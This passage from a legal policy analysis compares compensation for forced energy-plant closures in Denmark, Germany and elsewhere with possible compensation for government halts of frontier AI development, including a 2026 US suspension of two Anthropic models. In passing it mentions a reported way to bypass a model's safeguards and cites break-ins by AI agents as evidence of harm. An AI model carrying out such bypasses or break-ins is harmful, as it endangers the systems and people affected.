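An earlier exit date would have cut more emissions but cost Denmark more. Mehranvar reports that Denmark's climate minister said a faster exit would mean "incredibly expensive" compensation, and attributes the problem to investor-state arbitration. But the companies could also have relied on their concessions and on Danish property law, so an early exit would still have cost Denmark money even if it had left every investment treaty.

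### Germany's tenders for closing hard-coal plants

Germany paid the operators of some coal plants to close them early and will order the rest to close later without payment. In 2018 the government asked a commission of 31 members from industry, unions, science, environmental groups and the coal regions to plan the exit. The commission recommended, with one vote against, ending coal power by 2038. Parliament passed the coal exit act in July 2020.

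The act treats hard coal and lignite differently. German plants buy hard coal on the world market, while lignite, a softer brown coal, comes from open-pit mines beside the plants that burn it.

| Plants | How they close | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hard coal, early closure | Owners bid in tenders | Up to €165,000 per megawatt in the first round, €89,000 in the last |
| Hard coal, later closure | The regulator orders the oldest to stop first | None, except possibly for hardship |
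| RWE's lignite plants | Contract | €2.6 billion |
| LEAG's lignite plants | Contract | Up to €1.75 billion |

In the tenders, each owner named its price per megawatt of capacity for shutting down. The regulator ranked the bids by price and by the plant's past emissions, so the money went to the closures expected to cut the most emissions per euro. The maximum price fell over successive rounds, which gave owners a reason to bid early. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Counter-Memorial* (2025), a pleading in the arbitration over the act, reports that about 10,700 of 22,500 megawatts closed in return for payment. Paying the first round's maximum price for all of that capacity would have cost less than €1.8 billion. The actual cost was lower, since one winner in that round bid only €6,047 per megawatt.

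The tenders worked because owners who did not bid faced closure without payment. The commission had advised that only this threat would make them undercut each other. A tender also needs enough bidders. In the last round, in June 2023, the government wanted to close 542 megawatts but owners offered only 280, so every bidder won and the price cap alone limited the cost.

The government considered paying younger hard-coal plants separately but decided against it. The official in charge of drafting the act testified that such payments might have put the tenders at risk, presumably because owners would have waited for a better offer. He added that plants closing in the 2030s had ample time to prepare. Refusing separate payments was a reasonable way to limit spending, but owners of the newest plants, who had had the least time to recover their investment, had to choose between closing early and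 receiving no payment.

### Paying for a waiver: the lignite contracts

RWE in the west and LEAG in the east ran nearly all of Germany's lignite plants, so a tender would have produced little competition. Several plants share each mine, and if one closes, the others must cover the mine's fixed costs. An unplanned closure could therefore force the whole group to close. About 60,000 jobs depended on the industry.

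The government therefore negotiated a 2021 contract in which the operators accepted closing dates in return for the payments and gave up further legal claims over the exit, including treaty arbitration.

CAN Europe argues that lignite companies used the threat of treaty claims to obtain disproportionate sums. This criticism fits LEAG better than RWE, which as a German company could not use the Energy Charter Treaty against Germany. LEAG had Czech owners, and the Vattenfall tribunal had already rejected Germany's objection to claims by investors from other EU countries. But RWE received the larger payment, so the threat of arbitration cannot explain most of the cost.

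The contract's fixed price is easier to criticise. In 2022 RWE agreed to stop burning lignite by 2030, eight years early, for no extra money. That suggests the last eight years of operation were worth little to the company by then, although RWE also got permission to run two units for longer during the energy crisis. A government negotiating such a contract could ask for the payment to fall if the plants become unprofitable before their closing dates.

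A waiver binds only those who sign it, so parent companies and foreign minority owners should sign it as well as the company that runs the plant. It should name every forum, including arbitration, and every measure it covers. The owner should insist that its claims revive if the state fails to pay or a court makes the owner return the money.

### How EU state-aid review can delay payment

That last risk exists in the EU because the European Commission must approve such payments as state aid. It approved RWE's payment in December 2023, more than three years after the act, and LEAG's in November 2025, more than five years after it. According to the investor news article *RWE Aktie* (2026), the Commission reasoned that RWE needed an incentive to leave the market early because its plants were profitable, and that the payment was lower than the present value of the profits it would lose.

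A government in the EU must therefore offer enough for the owner to agree but no more than the owner is losing. To set that amount, it needs a forecast of the plant's profits, even if it settles out of court, and competitors may challenge the forecast. The EU's General Court is due to hear a case about aid for RWE's lignite exit on 2 December 2026, according to the news agency dpa-AFX, which did not name the claimant or the contested decision.

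### The Swiss shareholder who sued anyway

Azienda Elettrica Ticinese (AET), an electricity company owned by the Swiss canton of Ticino, holds 15.84 per cent of a hard-coal plant at Lünen in western Germany. The plant opened in 2013 and did not bid in the tenders, so AET expects the plant will have to stop burning coal in 2031. AET had counted on income from the plant until 2053.

In 2023 AET started an ICSID arbitration under the ECT. It alleges breaches including indirect expropriation, unfair treatment and discrimination, and UNCTAD puts the claim at €85.5 million. AET had invested only €23 million, according to taz's *Wie russische Oligarchen Staaten verklagen*. Cash's *Tessiner Stromversorger verklagt Deutschland auf rund 100 Millionen Euro* reports that the company says it does not oppose the coal exit and only wants fair compensation.

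AET complains that lignite operators received negotiated payments and that much older hard-coal plants received about half of the closure money. The first argument is weak, because the lignite plants were tied to mines and thousands of mining jobs. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that distinction in 2023 when it dismissed a complaint by STEAG, a German hard-coal company. AET's argument about age is stronger. The first 20 hard-coal plants to receive closure orders will have run for more than 50 years when they close, and Lünen for about 17. Germany answers that no older hard-coal plant will close after Lünen. This shows that the order of closure is consistent, but not that each owner has had a similar chance to recover its costs.

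Germany also argues that Lünen could have bid. RWE's Westfalen plant and two units at Vattenfall's Moorburg plant were even newer, and all three won in the first round. At the highest price accepted in that round, €150,000 per megawatt, Lünen's owners would have received about €110 million, including about €17 million for AET. But they would have had to give up years of income before 2031, and AET's stake was probably too small for it to decide whether the plant should bid.

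On the amount, Germany's pleading uses AET's own figures, which put the market value of the share at €11 million in January 2020 and the profit AET could still make by converting the plant to gas at €13.9 million. If the tribunal accepts both figures, AET will struggle to show that the act destroyed its investment. In its main pleading, Azienda Elettrica Ticinese (2024) denies that it had any duty to mitigate its loss.

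The tribunal may never reach these questions, because ICSID does not hear claims between states and Germany says the canton controlled AET's decision to invest. Germany adds in its *Respondent's Rejoinder on the Merits and Reply on Jurisdiction* (2026), filed in May, that Swiss law had required AET to sell its share and that there would be no dispute if AET had done so.

ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 7* (2025) gave the parties until 4 September 2026 to submit a list of issues for the tribunal to decide. No award is public, and taz still listed the case among four pending claims against Germany in autumn 2026.

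If AET wins its full claim of €85.5 million, the award would equal about 2 per cent of what Germany agreed to pay for lignite. Paying all of Lünen's owners at the same rate would have cost about €540 million. Alliance Sud, a Swiss development organisation that opposes the claim, reports that 79 per cent of the plant belongs to German municipal utilities, which cannot use the treaty. So Germany probably saved money by refusing to pay younger plants and accepting the risk of a lawsuit. But if AET won, its German partners would still get nothing for the same loss, and the award could encourage other claims. The Swiss utility BKW, which owns a third of a coal plant at Wilhelmshaven, has kept open the option of a claim, according to MeteoWeb's *Azienda svizzera sfida la Germania* (2025).

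### What the world's oil and gas claims might add up to

Critics say the prospect of such claims deters governments from acting, an effect known as regulatory chill. The best-known estimate of the sums at stake is in *Investor-state disputes threaten the global green energy transition*, which Tienhaara, Thrasher, Simmons and Gallagher published in *Science* in 2022. They started from the International Energy Agency's finding that the world needs no new oil and gas fields if it is to reach net zero emissions by 2050. They then used a commercial database to identify projects that governments would have to cancel, and checked which had foreign owners with access to treaty arbitration.

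The estimate values the protected projects at the present value of their expected profits. Projects not yet under development were worth US$60 billion to US$234 billion, depending on assumptions such as the oil price. Cancelling projects already under development would add US$32 billion to US$106 billion, for a maximum total of US$340 billion.

The maximum of 340 billion is an estimate of states' exposure, not a forecast of what they will pay. It assumes that every protected investor sues, wins and recovers the full expected profit, although some tribunals award only sunk costs for unbuilt projects. If investors won half of these claims by value and received half of what they asked for, states would owe 85 billion. But the estimate leaves out coal plants, pipelines, and companies that could still restructure to gain treaty protection.

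### Whether fear of claims weakens a halt

France's 2017 hydrocarbon law is the most disputed example. An early draft by the environment minister, Nicolas Hulot, would have stopped the renewal of oil and gas production concessions. Vermilion, a Canadian company that produced most of France's oil, objected before the Conseil d'État, the court that advises the government on bills, and invoked the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT). The law parliament passed that December generally allows production until 2040.

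Mehranvar writes in one passage that France softened the law after a company threatened to sue, and in another that it "reportedly" did so. The more cautious wording is right, because nobody can tell what changed the draft without the government's internal papers. The order of events fits her explanation, but the Conseil d'État also had to consider property rights under French and European law, and ministers had to consider jobs in the oil regions.

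There is better evidence that a claim delayed a law in New Zealand, where the government said openly in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of Philip Morris's claim against Australia before requiring plain cigarette packets. It passed the law in 2016, after Australia had won. In 2009, Vattenfall sued Germany for 1.4 billion dollars over the permits for its Moorburg plant in Hamburg, and the settlement gave it a less restrictive permit for using river water. Nine years after the settlement, Vattenfall won a payment to close the plant.

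Governments also report this pressure. Dupré and Kpenou cite a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which 22 per cent of respondents said they had received more than one threat of a claim over climate policy and had repeatedly considered this risk when designing measures. The survey does not show how many measures changed as a result.

Academic research has not settled whether investment treaties discourage governments from regulating. In her doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics (2014), Christine Côté looked for such an effect on health, safety and environmental regulation and found no clear sign of one. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott (2016) interviewed officials in Ontario and found that ministries had changed their vetting of proposals so that it took account of trade and investment treaties. Both findings could be right, because lawyers may remove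 a risky idea before it becomes a proposal that a researcher can count. A study that finds no effect on published rules is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

There is evidence that claims sometimes affect the timing and terms of a measure, but much weaker evidence that they commonly prevent halts altogether. Germany, the Netherlands and Italy all went ahead despite their exposure to claims. A concession to an owner is not always a policy failure, because a duty to compensate is partly meant to make governments consider what they take from people. Concessions do harm when a government gives way to a claim that would probably have failed, which is more likely if it has no lawyers able to assess the threat.

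### Drafting errors that raise the cost

An abrupt closing date gives the owner no time to repay loans, use up fuel or find a new use for the site. The Dutch government compensated the owner of the Hemweg coal plant, which had almost no notice, but not the owners of plants given five or ten years. If a danger is too urgent for a long notice period, the government can suspend the plant first and set the permanent closing date once it knows more. The order should explain why a later date would be inadequate.

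Promises made shortly before a reversal are expensive because owners invest in response to them. Germany had to pay for investments that its 2010 nuclear extension had encouraged, although the extension lasted only months. A cabinet reconsidering an industry should tell every ministry and licensing office to stop giving assurances and to warn, in any permit they still have to issue, that the policy is under review. Otherwise one office may approve a project that another is about to ban.

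Singling out one owner invites a discrimination claim and makes the halt look less like regulation. The law should select plants by criteria such as age, emissions or distance from houses, and officials should check how those criteria would affect every plant before the vote. Germany's nuclear closing dates looked general, but they cut Krümmel's working life far more than any other reactor's. If only one plant meets the criteria, the official record should show why the danger exists only there.

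Finally, a law that promises payment but sets no procedure may only start another dispute. Germany's coal act requires the government to make provision to avoid "undue hardship" for hard-coal plants opened since 2010, if they have neither won a tender nor been able to use the conversion subsidies. It does not specify whether this means money or an equivalent measure, and it gives no formula. Germany now points out that Lünen never applied under this clause, but an owner could fairly reply that it did not know what to apply for. A better clause would let owners apply to a named authority within, say, a year of the closure order, and would list the costs that count and the records that prove them. It would also set a deadline for the decision, allow an appeal to a court, and require an owner who accepts the money to waive all other claims over the halt.

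## What an AI developer could say a halt had taken

The owners in the energy cases could usually cite a licence, a lease or an allowance fixed by statute. An AI developer in the United States needs no federal licence to train a model, so it would have to base its claim on other property. If an order banned training models at least as capable as today's best but let companies keep selling their existing models, some of the developer's assets would lose most of their value and others would hardly be affected.

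### Data centres, chips and permits

Land, buildings and chips are plainly property. Quinn Emanuel adds the rights attached to a site, such as grid connections, water permits and tax agreements, because a finished data centre without power or an operating permit may be worth little.

A ban on training would leave all these rights in place. The chips that train a model can also run finished models for customers, so the state would argue, as the Netherlands did against Uniper, that the owner can still use the site. The owner's best answer is that every developer would stop training at the same time, which would lower the price of computing capacity, so it should collect evidence of what buyers would pay for its capacity after the order. An owner that built a remote campus only for training would have the best case, since Quinn Emanuel notes that much of the equipment has limited alternative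 use once installed.

Local building permits let a company build and run a data centre but give it no right to train a particular model. If a town withdraws such a permit, the owner has much the same claim as the owner of a halted power station. Quinn Emanuel counts more than fifty American localities that have imposed moratoria on data centres. But an owner can hardly demand payment for losing a permit that should never have been granted, as when Virginia courts voided the approvals for a planned campus of 37 buildings in 2025.

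### Contracts for computing capacity

Many developers rent computing capacity instead of owning it. Their contracts are property, but a halt that makes a contract useless does not necessarily take it. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a buyer lost a valuable contract for some of that steel. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. The same reasoning would apply to a developer with five years left on a contract for chips it may no longer use for training.

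The developer should first check what its contract says about changes in the law. If the contract lets the developer stop paying, the owner of the data centre bears the loss, and the developer has little to claim.

### Model weights as trade secrets

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. Musser explains that trade secret law is often the only legal protection for weights. Copyright requires a human author, but weights come from a mathematical process. Patents cover only inventions specific enough to define, but much of a developer's advantage lies in its data, management and staff know-how.

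The Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register its pesticides, and the agency could use the data to assess competitors' products. The Court held that this use could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data while the statute guaranteed secrecy. It found no taking of data submitted after Congress changed the terms in 1978, because Monsanto then knew how the agency might use them.

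Elon Musk's company xAI sued over AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, including the sources and owners of the datasets. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. On 4 March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general summaries threatened any trade secret. The case was on appeal in June, according to Musser.

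Forced disclosure permanently destroys a trade secret, while a ban on use leaves it intact. *Monsanto* supports the government's position here, because the Court said the secret's value lay in the competitive advantage of exclusive access. A developer would reply that exclusive access is worthless if nobody may use the information. That reply is persuasive against an order to switch a model off, but much less so against a ban on training, because the developer can still sell access to its finished models. Know-how for training larger models would lose more of its value, though some of it would still be useful for smaller ones.

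The developer would have its strongest claim if the government took the weights and used them itself, as it used Pewee Coal's mine. An order to delete them would be harder to challenge because the government would gain nothing from it, and courts disagree on whether the total-loss rule covers trade secrets.

Inspectors enforcing a halt may also need to see training records or weights. Musser suggests that the law should not promise permanent secrecy and should give developers a way to claim compensation. In *Monsanto* the Court accepted a system that sent such claims to arbitration first. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* an appeals court struck down a whole disclosure law that had no compensation procedure. A government that only needs to check compliance can avoid most of this risk by keeping confidential what its inspectors see.

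### Whether there is a licence to revoke

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release. Tom's Hardware reported that security agencies and the federal standards institute would build a classified benchmark to decide which models the order covers. The review is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing or pre-clearance requirement. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that the review can still delay a launch by more than 30 days, because it comes before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, a stage that usually precedes public release.

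In practice the government has gone further. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, removing them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. In July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The think tank, a critic of the administration, argues that this amounts to licensing without explicit authority from Congress.

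Nobody outside the system can say exactly what it requires. The administration finalised a detailed framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the range of models it covers as unknown. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two sources are not independent.

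Clearance under this system probably creates no property right. No known statute obliges the government to clear a model that meets set conditions, whereas the Italian decree obliged the ministry to issue Rockhopper's concession. Even formal fishing permits were not property in American Pelagic's case. A clearance also covers only the release of one finished model, not the training of the next. A foreign investor could cite a written clearance as an assurance, but only to claim money spent after it was given, such as launch costs, because the developer would already have paid for the training.

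An agency's lack of statutory authority may help a developer more in a suit to lift the halt than in a claim for compensation. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that Congress would have to pass a new law before agencies could require approval for AI models. If an agency halts a developer without such a law, the developer should therefore start by asking a court to block the order, as the offshore wind companies did.

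### When an entitlement would begin

Mark and Scher examine how a licensing system could survive a court challenge. Under their scheme, a developer would have to show that its model was safe before development began, and regulators could control training, the release of weights and customers' online access to the model. They see little risk from the constitutional guarantee of due process but advise regulators to define a developer's "entitlement" and when it begins. An entitlement is a benefit someone has a legal right to. The government cannot withdraw it without a fair procedure, but it does not always count as property that the government must pay for taking.

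Suppose a statute required one approval for training and another for release. A developer denied approval to train would have lost only an application. If the state stopped an approved training run halfway, the developer could point to its permit and the money it had spent in reliance on it, but not to a right to release the model. A developer that had met every condition for release but was refused approval could argue, as Rockhopper did, that the refusal took away a right it already held.

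Without such a statute, developers may train models simply because no federal law forbids it. Everyone has that freedom, so it is hard for one company to claim it as property. Expected income from models that nobody has trained is therefore the weakest item on the list. Germany's constitutional court refused to protect mere prospects of profit even for reactors already running.

A government that introduces licensing could therefore give developers a firmer right than they have now. If it wants to remain free to halt training later, each approval should state when the government may withdraw it and whether it must then pay compensation.

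### What each side had reason to expect

Governments have courted AI investment. The European Commission aims to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres, according to Quinn Emanuel. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, saying that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Jay Clayton, who heads the administration's task force on AI policy, said in October 2026 that the government should stay informed while "not holding people back from making these developments". But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that he also held developers responsible for what their products do and was considering mandatory incident reports.

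Statements like these are too general for a tribunal that requires a specific commitment. A tax agreement for a named data centre is much better evidence, but it supports an expectation about the building and its tax bill, not about future models.

Developers' own warnings would count against them. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested that there was a 25 per cent chance of disastrous outcomes. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports both remarks, and also reports that the two men and Elon Musk supported an industry-wide slowdown in 2026. A state could use these statements to show that the company knew of the problem when it invested, as the Netherlands did with a letter about carbon capture from Uniper's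 predecessor.

The warnings are good evidence that developers should have expected strict regulation, but weaker evidence that they expected a permanent ban without payment. A company can support a slowdown that also binds its competitors without agreeing to bear the cost of a halt alone. Developers can also argue that governments heard the warnings and kept encouraging investment. An endorsement in 2026 cannot show what a company expected when it bought chips in 2023. Remarks by Altman or Amodei do not prove what a lender or a rival developer believed, though the publicity makes it hard for anyone in the industry to claim ignorance.

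In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A developer could say that the government had chosen supervision over a halt. The government could point out that the one-page text is voluntary and contains no promise that Congress will keep to that choice.

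### The suits asking courts to restrict development

Three sets of plaintiffs have asked American courts to restrict AI development.

| Plaintiffs | Defendants | Order sought | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, which sued in June 2026 | OpenAI and Altman | No new models without outside oversight | Motion of 28 September pending |
| Eight states, which sued in October | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | No ruling reported |
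| Four nonprofits, which sued on 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business | No further development of the most advanced models | No ruling and no response filed |

Florida filed its motion in a state court in Highlands County, WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports. Earlier that month, a federal judge had returned the case to the state courts, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports, citing court records, that the motion is still pending. The eight states sued in courts across the country and also want financial penalties.

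The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in their complaint they call several practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI systems.

### Why a finding of public nuisance would matter

The nonprofits also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, and the Florida Department of Legal Affairs asks a court to end a "dangerous public nuisance." Under the exception in *Lucas*, the government takes nothing when it bans a use that property or nuisance law already prohibited. If a final judgment held that frontier training was a public nuisance under existing law, the government could argue that developers never had a right to do it. The argument would also help the government in a treaty case, because national law determines what rights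 the investor held.

A narrower judgment would help the government much less. Florida's original complaint concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, and a ruling that the product harmed children would not establish that all frontier training is a nuisance. A temporary injunction would not settle that question either, because a judge can grant one before trial. Nuisance law varies by state, so a ruling in Florida would not decide what a company may do at a data centre in Texas.

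The nonprofits have a harder task than plaintiffs in a typical nuisance case. Under *Lucas*, long use by similar owners ordinarily suggests that the common law does not forbid that use, and several large companies have trained frontier models openly for years. But frontier models are new and their capabilities change quickly, so a court could find that past tolerance is weak evidence that the common law permits the next model. Evidence of break-ins by AI agents would help the nonprofits more than executives' predictions, because it would show harm that has already happened.

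### Lenders, landlords and foreign shareholders

After a halt, a lender may hold a loan secured on chips that have lost their value. Quinn Emanuel notes that many investment treaties count loans and bonds as investments, but some exclude ordinary trade finance or short-term commercial claims. The lender must show that its own loan qualifies, even if the borrower's data centre clearly does. Many lenders could face this question at once, because new borrowing for AI infrastructure reached at least $200 billion in 2025.

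A landlord that rents a data centre to a developer would still have its building after a halt. If the tenant stopped paying, the landlord could sue the tenant, but it would struggle to show that the government had taken anything from it. It would be in a similar position to Westmoreland, whose coal mines lost their customers when Alberta ended coal power.

Foreign shareholders in an American developer could bring a treaty claim if their country has a treaty with the United States that provides for arbitration. If the developer also earned money from cloud services or advertising, their shares might keep most of their value, and the shareholders would then have to claim unfair treatment instead of expropriation.

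## Estimating liability for an order to stop frontier AI development

A government could stop frontier AI development with a six-month pause on all training above a set amount of computing power, an order making a company withdraw a model that customers already use, or a permanent ban on larger training runs. An American developer suing its own government would probably recover nothing for the pause and might recover nothing for the ban. Some foreign investors could bring claims under a treaty, but the countries where most of the money is don't have the most useful treaties with each other.

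### What an invented developer would claim

The figures in this example are illustrative. An American developer rents computing capacity for $6 billion a year under contracts with three years left to run. If training stopped, it would have no other use for 60 per cent of that capacity. The profits it expects from models it has not yet trained are worth $200 billion today, after all costs and at a discount rate of 12 per cent. Its existing models and other businesses are worth another $100 billion.

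A six-month pause would idle $1.8 billion of capacity, which is 60 per cent of half a year's rent. It would also delay $200 billion of future profits by six months, reducing their value to 200 ÷ 1.12^0.5, or about $189 billion, a loss of about $11 billion. The developer can add the two amounts, because it pays for the idle months and still has to pay for the training later, so its claim comes to about $12.8 billion.

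For a permanent ban, the developer would claim $200 billion in lost profits. If a tribunal compensated only wasted costs, the cost of the unusable capacity would be $10.8 billion over the three remaining years, before discounting.

Withdrawing a deployed model costs much less. If the model earns $500 million a month after running costs and the developer would have replaced it in eight months, the claim is $4 billion.

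### An American developer against the United States

The developer has no treaty claim against its own government, so it would have to sue for a taking in the Court of Federal Claims. Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, the court would weigh the *Penn Central* factors instead of treating the pause as a total loss. The $12.8 billion loss is about 4 per cent of the company's $300 billion value, and in *CCA Associates* a loss of 18 per cent was far too small to support a takings claim.

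A permanent ban would remove two thirds of the company's value, which is less than the loss of well over 85 per cent that the court has generally required. The government could add that existing models would earn money for longer if nobody could train a better one. That argument would be weaker if foreign rivals continued training and overtook the developer.

A start-up that had raised money to train its first model and had nothing else to sell would lose almost everything. It would have the strongest takings claim in the industry, but it would still have to persuade the court that its case differs from *Central Eureka*, where the government closed gold mines without paying compensation, and that the total-loss rule covers more than land.

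An order to withdraw one company's model singles out that company, which helps a takings claim. But $4 billion is little more than 1 per cent of the company's value, and the company keeps the model's weights. It has more to gain from asking a court to cancel the order than from seeking compensation.

### The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

The closest real event to a withdrawal order began on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive. It required an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

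Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone on the day of the government's order because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). The order did not require the company to cut off Americans, so in a compensation claim the government could argue that Anthropic's own decision caused most of the loss. This argument would be weak for the first few days, because Anthropic had no practical way to serve only Americans. It would get stronger over time if the company could have built a nationality check and did not.

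In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and said the weaknesses this revealed were minor and that other public models could find them too. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. The government could quote this to argue that the company expected such orders, while Anthropic could answer that it had never accepted one without evidence or a proper procedure.

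Fortune (2026) reported that in late June the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

No claim for payment from the government is publicly known. The only reported lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that builds software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing that it exceeded the export control and emergency powers statutes and that the company had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the directive, so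 no court decided whether export law allowed it (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026).

Legion would have struggled to claim compensation for its contract, because under *Omnia Commercial* the government does not take a contract merely by making it impossible to perform. Anthropic would have had a different difficulty, because its other models stayed available and many customers could switch to them. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) relays a Forbes report that Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June. Such refunds are easy to prove, but they are probably a small part of what a developer loses.

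An 18-day suspension would interrupt about $300 million of the hypothetical developer's income. If its older models still brought in 70 per cent of that, it would lose about $90 million.

### Why Anthropic asked for cancellation

Anthropic had already sued the government that year, asking the courts to set aside another measure. The dispute began when the company refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. It ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The designation restricted who could buy from Anthropic but did not stop it from training models.

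Anthropic won the first case on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it proper notice. She relied heavily on officials' own actions. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the defence secretary had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology days before calling it a risk, and that the government was still discussing how to use Mythos in sensitive work. Lin cancelled the measures and granted an injunction and a declaration, according to Mondaq. Those remedies protect Anthropic's future sales but do not compensate it for sales already lost.

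The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, because it applied a statute with different wording. The statute in the California case required a risk from "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covered "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

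Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes such petitions as generally unlikely to succeed but gives this one better odds than most. The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

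A developer facing a halt should therefore challenge every legal basis at once, because a victory under one statute may not help if the government has also used another. It also needs an interim injunction, because without one it could win a challenge to a six-month pause just as the pause ended. Lin paused the government's measures early in the case, but her final ruling came almost six months after the designation.

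A developer can sue to cancel the order first without losing its takings claim, as long as the first case ends before the six-year limit runs out.

### An American developer against the UK or an EU state

A British or German ban on training would apply only to training in that country. An American developer that trains its models in Texas would lose the use of any computing capacity it rents in Britain or Germany, but little else. An order to withdraw a model from the market could cost the developer more. If the invented developer earned 5 per cent of its model income in Britain, losing eight months of British sales would cost it $200 million.

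The United States has no investment treaty with the UK, Germany, France, the Netherlands or Ireland that lets an American company bring arbitration. Some western European countries have older commercial treaties with the United States that protect property, but only governments can bring cases under them. The United States brought one against Italy after the mayor of Palermo requisitioned an American-owned electronics factory, and lost at the International Court of Justice in 1989.

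Nine EU states in central and eastern Europe (Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Slovakia) have investment treaties with the United States from the 1990s. The EU court's objection in *Komstroy* does not apply to American investors. Like the US treaty with Argentina, these treaties allow measures "necessary" for essential security, so arbitrators would decide whether the halt was necessary. An American developer could therefore have a treaty claim for a data centre in Poland that it would not have for an identical one in Germany.

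Elsewhere the developer would have to sue in national courts, where it could rely on the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights held in *James v. United Kingdom* (1986) that the Convention's reference to international law protects only foreign owners. An American company would therefore have a slightly better argument for compensation than a local rival, but it would still face the reasoning that defeated Uniper, and the industry's own warnings about AI would count against it.

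Liability would also depend on the form of the British order. If ministers or a regulator acted unlawfully, a court could cancel the order and sometimes award damages. If Parliament imposed the ban in an act, British judges could declare the act incompatible with the Convention but could not set it aside. The developer would then have to seek compensation at the European Court of Human Rights.

In the EU, the order might come from the European Commission rather than a state, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand that a company withdraw a general-purpose model. A claim for damages would then go to the EU's own courts, where the developer would have to prove that the Commission committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect the developer. In *FIAMM* (2008), the Court of Justice refused to recognise a general duty to compensate for harm caused by lawful EU legislation.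 A developer whose model really was dangerous would probably lose.

### Foreign shareholders and data-centre owners

Many large investors in American AI companies come from countries, such as Japan, Britain and Germany, that have no treaty allowing their investors to take the United States to arbitration over a halt. Investors from nine EU states can bring such claims under investment treaties, and investors from Singapore and South Korea can do so under trade agreements.

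The Singaporean and Korean agreements have security exceptions for measures that the state itself "considers necessary". The Korean agreement also requires the tribunal to find that the exception applies whenever a state invokes it. A Korean shareholder could therefore lose its whole claim as soon as the United States cited security, even if officials had little evidence. A Czech or Polish shareholder would have a better chance, because its tribunal could examine whether the halt was necessary.

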